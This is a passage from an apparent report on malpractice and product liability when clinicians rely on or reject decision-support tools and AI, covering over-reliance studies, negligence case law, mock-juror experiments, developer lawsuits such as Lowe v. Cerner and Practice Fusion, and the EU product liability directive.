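So deciding first did not improve accuracy. But the advice in that trial contained no planted errors, so the trial could not test whether deciding first protects doctors when the AI is wrong. In the dermatology study, all the physicians answered before seeing the model's answer, and they still gave up 35% of their right answers when the model was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after seeing the AI's analysis.

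With a language model, the order in which the doctor and the tool answer can also bias the tool. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer, in a sample of these cases its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should give the model only the case and wait for its reply before sharing their own answer.

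Asking professionals to decide before they see a score is still useful because it creates the record an institution needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. It also keeps doctors practicing the unaided judgment they need to catch an error. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

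## Judging when using or ignoring a tool is negligent

A doctor who follows a wrong score or dismisses a right one may face a malpractice suit. American law generally protects judges from damages suits over their rulings, so most of the law and evidence on when using or ignoring a tool is negligent comes from medicine.

Professional custom has traditionally set the standard of care for doctors. Expert witnesses tell the jury what other physicians normally do, and a doctor who does the same is usually not found negligent. According to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Under the custom rule, a tool becomes part of the standard of care once doctors in that field normally use it, but a court applying the reasonable-physician rule can require it earlier.

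### When courts set custom aside

The leading case on this point concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, which lost coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and its evening report had predicted "fresh to strong" winds. Neither master heard it because their radio sets, which they owned personally, did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, and masters who testified said that the morning report had influenced them. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter too if he had received a report like the evening one.

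The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to supply radios. According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge disagreed because he found that almost all coastal tugs used them. Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), found no such custom, since only one line supplied radios, but still held the owner liable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A working set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned a tug's master of dangers he could not learn about any other way.

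The ruling is narrower than its most quoted lines suggest. Hand wrote that he did not need to decide what happens when a whole trade neglects a precaution, because some owners already had radios, and a court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". The same is true of many clinical tools today, which some hospitals have and others do not.

Washington's highest court went further and condemned a practice that a whole profession followed. Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 and returned many times, mostly about her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her vision. Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of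 older people. A jury found for the doctors.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington reversed that verdict, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and left only the damages for a new trial. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and that giving it involved no judgment. Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, or liability without fault.

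The court did not consider how many healthy people the test would flag. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of them, doctors would have to follow up about 250 false alarms for each case of glaucoma they found in this age group. Utter noted that patients with a high reading need further tests. Routine testing might still have been worthwhile, since blindness is a grave harm, but judging that requires counting the cost of follow-up as well as the first test, which a court can easily overlook when it is looking back at one patient who went blind.

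Unlike many probabilistic decision aids, radios and pressure tests provide information that is usually right and hard to get elsewhere. Most of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts at Michigan were wrong, so a hospital's decision not to use it would be weak evidence of carelessness. The argument for negligence would be stronger with IDx-DR, which missed few cases and whose false alarms do little harm. Even so, a family doctor who sends diabetic patients to an eye specialist does not need the software.

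### Guidelines as evidence for both sides

Clinical practice guidelines, in which medical societies and other bodies recommend how to treat a condition, are the nearest precedent for decision aids. Both give doctors general advice that may not suit a particular patient. *The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011) traces how American courts came to admit guidelines. At first, lawyers could use medical texts only to challenge an opposing expert. Since 1975, the federal rules of evidence, which many states have copied, have also let experts use an authoritative text to support their opinions directly. Guidelines now usually reach the jury this way. Judges consider who wrote the guidelines and whether the expert accepts them as reliable, and have rejected guidelines that failed tests of impartiality.

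Guidelines can protect a doctor. In *Frakes v. Cardiology Consultants*, a 1997 Tennessee case, a cardiologist examined a man with chest pain, ran heart tests and decided the man did not need to stay in the hospital. The man died at home three hours later. His widow sued and lost, largely because the cardiologist introduced guidelines from the two main American heart associations, which most experts accepted as the profession's standard.

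Patients' lawyers have made more use of practice guidelines than physicians' lawyers have. Hyams et al. (1995), in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed claims files from two malpractice insurers. According to *Guidelines don’t boost potential for litigation* (1997), only 17 of 259 claims from 1990 to 1992 involved a guideline, which counted against the physician in 12 cases and in the physician's favor in four. These figures probably understate how much guidelines protect physicians, because a lawyer who finds that the physician followed one may never file the claim. With only 17 cases, the three-to-one ratio is also very uncertain.

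In the 1990s, Maine adopted 20 medical guidelines in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. Doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed a guideline, but patients could not use one to show that a doctor had departed from it. Mackey and Liang report that doctors seldom used the defense in court, and that studies found no significant drop in malpractice claims or in the unnecessary tests that doctors order for fear of being sued. They also warn that such a law may push doctors to follow a guideline against their own judgment. A similar law for software would create the same pressure, and vendors can also change their programs without review by a medical society.

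Kusterbeck, writing for emergency physicians, quotes the lawyer Kenneth Rashbaum, who expects that plaintiffs will also argue that a hospital would not have vetted and adopted a decision aid unless it regarded the advice as the standard of care. If a judge accepted this, a doctor who departed from the advice could contest little except whether the departure caused the harm. Rashbaum's answer for the defense is that the software has "neither eyes nor hands nor instruments on the patient". Another lawyer, Victor Moldovan, says that a recommended pathway is only a suggestion, so whether a doctor followed it does not settle whether the doctor was negligent. Moldovan's view fits how courts treat guidelines, as evidence that experts interpret. Hospitals could help by stating in their policies when they expect staff to act on an alert and when only to consider it.

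### Skounakis: a program's advice, judged as medicine

Michelle Skounakis had been on a weight-loss program for almost six months when her progress stalled. Her doctor, Melissa Sotillo, a specialist in obstetrics and gynecology, used software from a company called Dr. G's to choose treatments. Following the software's recommendation, Sotillo prescribed the thyroid hormone Cytomel to Skounakis, who had already received the weight-loss drug phendimetrazine. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within 15 days.

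Her husband sued the doctor, her practice and the company. His main expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, said the two drugs together had raised her heart rate and torn a small plaque in the artery. He also faulted Sotillo for taking an incomplete history, for treating a patient whose body mass index was below the 30 that the consent form required, and for not knowing that Cytomel carried a prominent warning about its use for weight loss.

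The trial judge barred Decter's testimony. He considered Decter unqualified to criticize a general practitioner's treatment, and unqualified to criticize the program because he was not a software expert. He also found that Decter had not adequately supported his conclusions. With no expert left, the husband lost without a trial.

In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed all of this and sent the case back for trial. The court held that Decter could testify about what a careful general practitioner would have done because he spent most of his time treating patients. His inexperience with these particular drugs was for the jury to weigh. He had criticized the treatment the program endorsed, and he did not have to explain how the code produced that recommendation. The opinion binds only the parties, so other New Jersey courts need not follow it.

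This was the right approach to that claim, because any physician could compare the recommended drugs with their labels, as Sotillo should have done. Requiring a software expert would have made it harder to sue over bad advice from a program than over the same advice from a textbook. Using software did not lower the standard of care for Sotillo, since both sides agreed that she had to meet a general practitioner's standard.

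The opinion is less helpful for judging a tool that produces a probability. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, points out that the court did not decide what accuracy people can reasonably expect from a decision aid, and doubts that practicing physicians are the right experts on that question. Suppose a score puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 14%, and the doctor sends the patient home. A physician can testify about what a careful doctor does with a 14% risk, but a different expert would have to testify about whether 14% of patients with that score have sepsis.

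### Too many warnings, and none at all

Drug-interaction software warns so often that doctors stop reading the warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* cites one study in which clinicians rated only one alert in nine as helpful, and another in which they went ahead with 88% of the orders that had triggered an alert. The software logs every warning and what the doctor did next. If a patient is later harmed, the log is evidence that the doctor received a warning and ignored it. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" because a bad system makes it impossible to pay attention to every alert, yet records each failure to do so.

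A trial makes the problem worse because it focuses on the alert that was right. If a doctor has overridden 800 useless warnings and one important one, the jury hears mainly about the important one. The doctor's lawyer can reply with figures on the other 800, but only if the hospital has kept and reviewed its records.

Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, proposed that experts agree on a short list of drug interactions serious enough to deserve an alert, and that professional societies and regulators endorse it. Vendors, who fear suits over any interaction they leave out, would then have a reason to remove alerts for the rest. Ridgely and Greenberg argued that a widely accepted list would become part of the standard of care, so a doctor would face little extra legal risk over a rare interaction left off it. They were less sure about a law shielding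 doctors who use such software from liability, because they thought it unnecessary if the software worked well and unhelpful if it did not.

They also acknowledged in 2012 that there was almost no case law on the subject, so their account of the risk was a prediction. Still, fear of liability can change how vendors design alerts even before any court reaches a verdict.

Having no warnings can also be costly. *Reducing Risk with Clinical Decision Support* (Zuccotti, Maloney and colleagues, 2014) describes an expert panel's review of 477 closed malpractice claims from one insurer and seven hospitals in the Boston area. The panel considered 359 of the claims substantiated and in 195 found a point at which someone could have intervened. It then looked for types of decision support that might have helped, such as an alert about an important test result. Claims for which it found at least one accounted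 for $40.3 million, or 58.9% of the money paid.

The number of preventable claims is less impressive than the money. Zuccotti and colleagues write that decision support might have prevented more than half of malpractice events, but Fierce Healthcare reports the figure as 123 of the 477 claims, or about a quarter. That is 63% of the 195 claims in which someone could have intervened. Either estimate is close to an upper limit. The reviewers knew that each case had ended in a claim, and they asked whether a tool might have had a role, not whether a busy doctor would have noticed its alert and acted on it. Decision support would have prevented far fewer claims if doctors had overridden alerts at the usual rates.

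A patient's lawyer could still cite such figures to argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a hospital was careless to go without a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), however, concludes that failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent because its use is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes an emerging argument that this will change as some tools become accurate and common enough that a doctor could have avoided an error by using one.

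### What mock jurors think

Most malpractice claims settle, and the terms depend on what each side expects a jury to do. Legal scholars first assumed that juries would punish doctors for unusual treatment, whatever a computer had recommended. Price, Gerke and Cohen, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, argued on similar grounds that the safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. They regretted this result, because a tool that only confirms existing practice cannot improve it.

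Tobia and colleagues tested the assumption in March 2020 on a national sample of American adults. Each person read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of participants for failing comprehension checks, leaving 1,356.

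Largely the same team repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table shows the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
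|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose unsurprisingly got the lowest rating in every group, having departed from both normal practice and the AI. The two middle rows are more informative because the AI and normal practice disagreed there. If participants had cared only about normal practice, they would have rated the doctor who rejected the unusual dose much higher than the doctor who accepted it. Instead, Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and the later groups showed no significant difference. Following normal practice therefore protected the doctor less than Price, Gerke and Cohen had expected.

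The ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts. Participants heard no experts, did not deliberate, and read that the AI system had all its regulatory approvals. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, so attitudes may still be changing.

Later experiments asked people to find for one side. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One of the two cases was a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain. The share of people who sided with the patient depended on the AI's result:

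| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its negative results were wrong | about one-third |
| AI found the bleed | nearly three-quarters |

In each case, the radiologist missed the bleed. The radiologist lost far more support when the AI caught it than they gained when the AI missed it too. Brown University reports that people who learned the AI's error rates were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to think of AI as "magic". Positive predictive value is the most useful figure for defending a doctor who dismissed an alert, because it shows what share of such alerts were false.

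In a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the same group varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had missed the brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when AI wasn't mentioned, though the two studies asked different questions.

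Reading the scan first does not change what happened to this patient, so jurors were evidently responding to the radiologist's effort. Effort is reasonable to consider, since negligence law judges care and not results. But the jurors' response may give hospitals a legal reason to adopt a slower routine before anyone has shown that it helps patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis were no more accurate than those who saw it first.

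### Followed or rejected, right or wrong

Every use of a tool falls into one of four combinations, and only two of them normally lead to a lawsuit.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows it** | The advice causes no harm | Harm, and the doctor must justify relying on the tool |
| **Doctor rejects it** | Harm, and the log may contain the warning | The doctor's judgment prevents harm |

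When a doctor follows wrong advice, the main issue is whether a careful colleague would have noticed the problem. Sotillo could have found the warning on the Cytomel label. A doctor relying on a score built from hundreds of variables may have nothing comparable to check, so a patient would have more trouble proving carelessness. The case for liability would be stronger if the patient's symptoms contradicted the score or if the hospital knew that the tool worked badly on such patients.

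When a doctor rejects advice that turns out to be right, the outcome can make the decision look worse than it was. Whether it was careless depends on how likely the alert was to be right and how easily the doctor could have checked it. In Cleveland, about one in five alerts from Epic's second sepsis model was right. A doctor might sensibly decline to give strong antibiotics on that evidence alone, but not examining the patient would be much harder to defend, because an examination is quick and sepsis can kill.

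Rejecting wrong advice protects patients, but it rarely appears in any court file, and many hospitals do not record it. Doctors therefore see colleagues blamed for overruling a tool but almost never credited for it, which encourages them to defer to the tool. Suppose a radiologist has examined 100 flagged scans and thinks each has a 2% chance of showing a real bleed. If she dismisses all the flags, about two patients will have bleeds that she missed, and in the Brown experiment nearly three-quarters of people sided with such a patient. If she orders more tests for everyone, about 98 patients will undergo them unnecessarily, and few will have grounds to sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says that this subjects patients to anxiety and extra tests and makes health care more expensive for everyone else.

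Lawyers disagree about whether a doctor should write down the reason for accepting or rejecting a tool's advice. Rashbaum warns that mentioning the tool in the record invites costly demands for documents on how the vendor developed it, and may suggest that the doctor relied on "the machine". Moldovan thinks the record needs to support the treatment but need not mention the recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a September 2026 article by the British ethicist Daniel Sokol, who advises doctors to record grounds for the decision other than the system's recommendation. Sokol also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that list the use of AI as a possible factor.

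Sokol's advice is better wherever the software logs its own alerts, because leaving out a note doesn't hide the alert. A note such as "alert reviewed, patient examined, no fever, blood pressure normal" lets a jury judge the decision by what the doctor knew at the time. Without the note, the log contains only the warning and the fact that the doctor overrode it.

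## Dividing liability among professional, institution and developer

A patient who is injured after a tool gives a wrong result may be able to sue the professional who used the tool, the hospital that installed it and the company that made it. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello illustrates this with a hypothetical patient, Mr. Park. His hospital's sepsis model checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk reaches 25%. Nurses used to screen every patient at the start of a shift by observation and with a simpler, less accurate calculator. Mr. Park has just had surgery, and several of his vital signs are unusual even when he is well. The model sends no alert, the nurse notices his decline too late, and he dies of sepsis.

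| Whom the family sues | What the family must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | A careful nurse would have noticed sooner | Nothing suggested that the model was wrong about this patient |
| The hospital | It was careless in choosing, setting up or maintaining the tool | The new tool was more accurate on average than the old method |
| The developer | The software was defective, or its maker careless, and this caused the death | A missed case does not prove a defect, and software may not count as a product |

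American law has no general rule for dividing damages when software contributes to an injury. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, no federal statute assigns shared responsibility to AI systems, and doctors are liable for malpractice whether or not they used one.

### Obstacles to suing the developer

It is hard to prove a defect in a tool that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes. The second version of Epic's sepsis model missed 40% of cases at the threshold researchers chose, so one missed patient is not evidence of bad design. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. For a sepsis model, that could mean proving that a different threshold or set of inputs would have detected the patient's sepsis without giving nurses too many false alarms. The patient's lawyers can rarely do that without access to the model.

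Causation is difficult to prove because a person usually acts between the tool's output and the injury, so the developer can argue that the doctor made the decision. Mello adds that causation is also hard to prove when doctors make fewer mistakes on average with the tool than without it, because the patient might have suffered the same injury had the tool never existed.

The learned-intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs, protects makers against claims that they failed to warn the patient. A drug maker generally meets its duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risks. If courts extend the doctrine to clinical software, a developer that gives hospitals honest figures on its tool's errors would have a strong defense, even if no patient saw them. The doctrine suits a drug-interaction alert better than a complex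 risk score that the doctor cannot check. It hardly suits IDx-DR, because no clinician interprets the images.

Federal pre-emption blocks some suits. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rules out most state-law damages claims over devices with premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. In *Sherry Walker v. Medtronic, Incorporated* (2012), the Fourth Circuit rejected a plaintiff's argument that her claims should survive because the device had not worked as its approval specified. But most clinical software either reaches the market through easier routes, which generally leave state claims intact, or is not legally a device, in which case this pre-emption does not apply.

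June Rodgers's son Christian was shot dead in New Jersey in 2017, allegedly by a man whom a court had released a few days earlier. The state's courts used the PSA, the bail score from the Dane County trial, and Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for it. Her suit failed because of doubt about whether software is a product.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's claim for two reasons. First, the foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, a point Rodgers had not contested on appeal. Second, the score was a formula, not tangible property or anything like it. The court treated it as information and guidance, and said that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns. Rodgers argued that a flawed score made the whole release system unsafe, but the court answered that the statute covers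 defective products, not everything that causes harm.

The first reason would not help a company that sells its software, but the second might. The opinion is not binding precedent, and it left open whether the score had caused the death. The trial judge had doubted that it had, and Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quotes his view that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision".

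### What 51 court decisions show

Few courts have decided cases about medical AI, so Mello and Guha looked at software more broadly in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, inside and outside health care. Most cases about medical software fell into three groups.

- Software that manages care or resources fails, and patients sue the developer or the hospital. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had not updated the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software handled administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.
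- A professional consults software about a patient and follows bad advice. The patient sues the professional, the developer or both.
- Software inside a device malfunctions, or someone sets it up wrongly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine.

Patients often lost because they could not identify a specific flaw in the software, and showing that it gave a wrong answer was not enough. They also struggled to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a result, since a model may work well for most patients and badly for a few. Courts did not appear to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about an ordering screen could influence a later case about a statistical model.

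Mello and Guha advise hospitals to weigh four things before adopting a tool: how likely it is to make errors and what kind, how likely someone is to catch them in time, how much harm an uncaught error could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. By these measures, a sepsis alert carries more legal risk than a reminder to check a patient's thyroid, because nurses have little time to correct a missed case of sepsis and the harm can be fatal.

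Most claims settle without a court opinion, and many injured patients never sue. The 51 decisions therefore show which legal arguments judges have accepted, but not how often software injures people or how much hospitals and developers pay. This limitation affects all research on court opinions.

### Lowe v. Cerner: an order that started the next morning

Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea, had his gallbladder removed at a Virginia hospital on April 5, 2016. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously overnight. She entered the order in software made by Cerner, selecting "daily" for frequency and "once" for recurrence.

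The hospital had set "once" to mean a start time of 10:00 a.m., based on when its pharmacy filled medication orders. But the order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and Cerner had built that display so the hospital could not change it. The correct start time appeared only on a second screen, at the end of a list of 30 orders. Booth would have had to scroll to read it, and the software let her approve the whole list without doing so. The next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered severe brain damage.

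His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, partly because her experts had not ruled out the mistakes of the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital as causes of the injury.

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to send the case back for trial. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several legal causes, and each careless party is liable for it. To avoid liability by blaming someone else, Cerner would have to prove that its own carelessness had not contributed "in the slightest degree". The court also held that federal certification of the software was not decisive, because a plaintiff may rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect. Lowe's experts had used published usability standards for health record systems.

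How much a developer might pay depends heavily on how the state divides liability. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and finds the developer 20% at fault. In states that hold each party liable for the whole injury, the patient can collect the full amount from the developer, less any credit for settlements. In states that hold each party liable only for its own share, the developer owes $2 million.

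Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it had a "deep pocket". Her settlement with the hospital was subject to Virginia's cap on malpractice awards. Such caps give patients a reason to seek the rest from the developer. Wilkinson also pointed out that hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and that nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs and had not followed the anesthesiologist's separate instruction to monitor him.

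The arguments that others shared the blame are good, but they do not clear Cerner. In 2009 a doctor at another hospital had complained that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day, and Cerner had responded by making the start time more visible at that hospital. The learned-intermediary doctrine would not have helped Cerner either, because Lowe claimed that nobody had warned the surgeon.

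The court ruled only that a jury could find the software defective, and the decision is not binding precedent. The court analyzed the software under Virginia's product law, which the law firm Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) took as a sign that the debate over whether software is a product is far from settled.

### Sampson v. HeartWise: a license that left decisions to the clinic

Joshua Sampson, 29, wanted to know whether he had inherited the heart defect that killed his father. In August 2015 he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that offered a screening program from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests, HeartWise employees entered the results into its software, and the software labeled each one normal or abnormal. It rated the ultrasound of his heart's main pumping chamber normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health.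 He died that October of an inherited heart condition.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the widow of a 29-year-old patient sued HeartWise, the clinic that used its program, and the clinic's two doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise in May 2023. Under the license, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the court held that diagnosis was the doctors' job. HeartWise could have been responsible for entering data wrongly or using inaccurate criteria, but the widow had neither alleged these errors nor offered evidence of them. Her own expert, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic because the program was built for people in their fifties and, he said, a 29-year-old should not have been in it.

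Mello and Guha write that the claims against the doctors could go to trial because of the allegation that they should have questioned the software's result. The opinion gives a narrower reason: the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss the negligence claims, so he should not have dismissed them. The court did not decide whether relying on the report was careless.

A contract can make a doctor responsible for checking results without ensuring that anyone checks them. In Sampson's case, one of the doctors testified that he did not think HeartWise received the ultrasound images, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. HeartWise could therefore say that the clinic was responsible for diagnosis, while the clinic had a report listing the result as normal.

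However, the court revived the widow's claim that HeartWise's website had misled her husband about what the tests could detect. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to say in their marketing and training, as well as their contracts, that a tool does not replace a doctor's judgment.

### Practice Fusion: a prompt that a drug maker paid for

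*Lowe* and *Sampson* concerned mistakes, but Practice Fusion, which gave doctors free health record software, deliberately designed an alert to sell opioids. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* reports that Purdue, which makes OxyContin, paid nearly $1 million for the alert and admitted in November 2020 that one purpose was to increase its sales.

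According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the company estimated in 2015 that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. Purdue's marketing staff helped design it. The finished program prompted doctors to record a pain score, ask detailed questions about the pain, and then choose a treatment from a menu.

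The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. Federal guidelines published four months before the launch recommended that doctors prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and begin with immediate-release drugs if they did start opioids. Employees of both companies had read the guidelines but did not build them into the alert. In December 2016 a Purdue lawyer suggested pausing the program, but it ran until spring 2019 and produced about 230 million alerts.

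Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The higher rate alone does not show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because the later prompts appeared only for patients with significant or chronic pain, whose doctors would have prescribed more painkillers anyway.

The money from Practice Fusion's settlement went to the federal government and the states, not to patients who became addicted. A patient suing the doctor could point to the drug's label, which reserved it for severe pain that other treatments could not control. The doctor could reply that the alert did not name a brand and gave little reason to suspect a drug maker's involvement. The settlement required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it, but that requirement did not apply to other companies.

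### Who agrees to pay

Hospitals and developers can decide in advance who will pay for an error. Mello and Guha say hospitals have bargaining power because many developers compete for their business and data. They suggest an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. The developer might pay for errors in the model's output, while the hospital pays for errors from poor installation or misuse. Mello also advises hospitals to require developers to carry adequate insurance and to reject disclaimers buried in the terms of use.

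An indemnity from the developer lets the hospital recover what it has paid the patient, but only if the developer can pay. It does not reduce what the patient can claim from the hospital. A small hospital buying from a large vendor may also have to accept the vendor's terms, including a clause like the one in the HeartWise license.

The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, is now called Digital Diagnostics. It states in a brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The promise makes sense for a tool whose results no clinician checks. The developer is also better placed to bear the cost. If a clinic screens 1,000 patients of whom 19% have the disease, the software will miss about 24 of the 190 at the rate found in its trial. Most of those 24 will not go blind as a result, and the company can estimate the cost of missed cases across all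 its customers and include it in the price.

A promise in a brochure is not a contract, and the meaning of "performance" is open to dispute. A clinic may still be responsible for a blurred photograph or for failing to refer a patient whom the software flagged. Developers of tools that only advise a doctor have much less reason to make a similar promise, because the law already lets them argue that the doctor made the decision.

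### The European Union's new product liability law

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 defines software as a product, which settles the question on which Rodgers lost. The definition includes AI systems and applies whether the software is supplied on a device or over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not treat information as a product. A clinical score sold as a program is therefore covered, but the same formula published in a journal probably is not.

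A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if its defective product causes death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or certain damage to property and data. These harms do not include wrongful detention after a bad risk score. A company or hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, can count as the manufacturer.

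An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The plausibility requirement is a lower threshold than the one Martell Chubbs faced in California, where he had to show a specific need for TrueAllele's code.

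The court must presume that a product is defective if any of these is true:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.

If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

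These rules would help a family like Mr. Park's, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is how often a sepsis model can be wrong before it is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. A missed case would seldom be an obvious malfunction.

Under the directive, if both a defect and a doctor's mistake caused the injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Makers also cannot limit their liability to patients by contract. A clause like HeartWise's could still help show what the software was for, but it would not excuse a defect.

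The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Patients generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, they have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

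The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive does not normally cover doctors and hospitals that only use a tool, so a patient who blames them must still rely on national rules on fault and proof.

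## Why general-purpose models are harder to classify, test and admit

Epic's sepsis model, COMPAS and STRmix are each built for one kind of question. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, may check a drug dose for a doctor and then summarize a lease for a lawyer. Regulators and judges relied on properties of the earlier tools that a general-purpose model has only in part, or only after someone adapts it to a single task.

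### Five properties of the earlier tools

The table compares a specialized tool, a general-purpose model that a professional uses through a public chatbot, and the same model in a product that a company has restricted to one task and tested.

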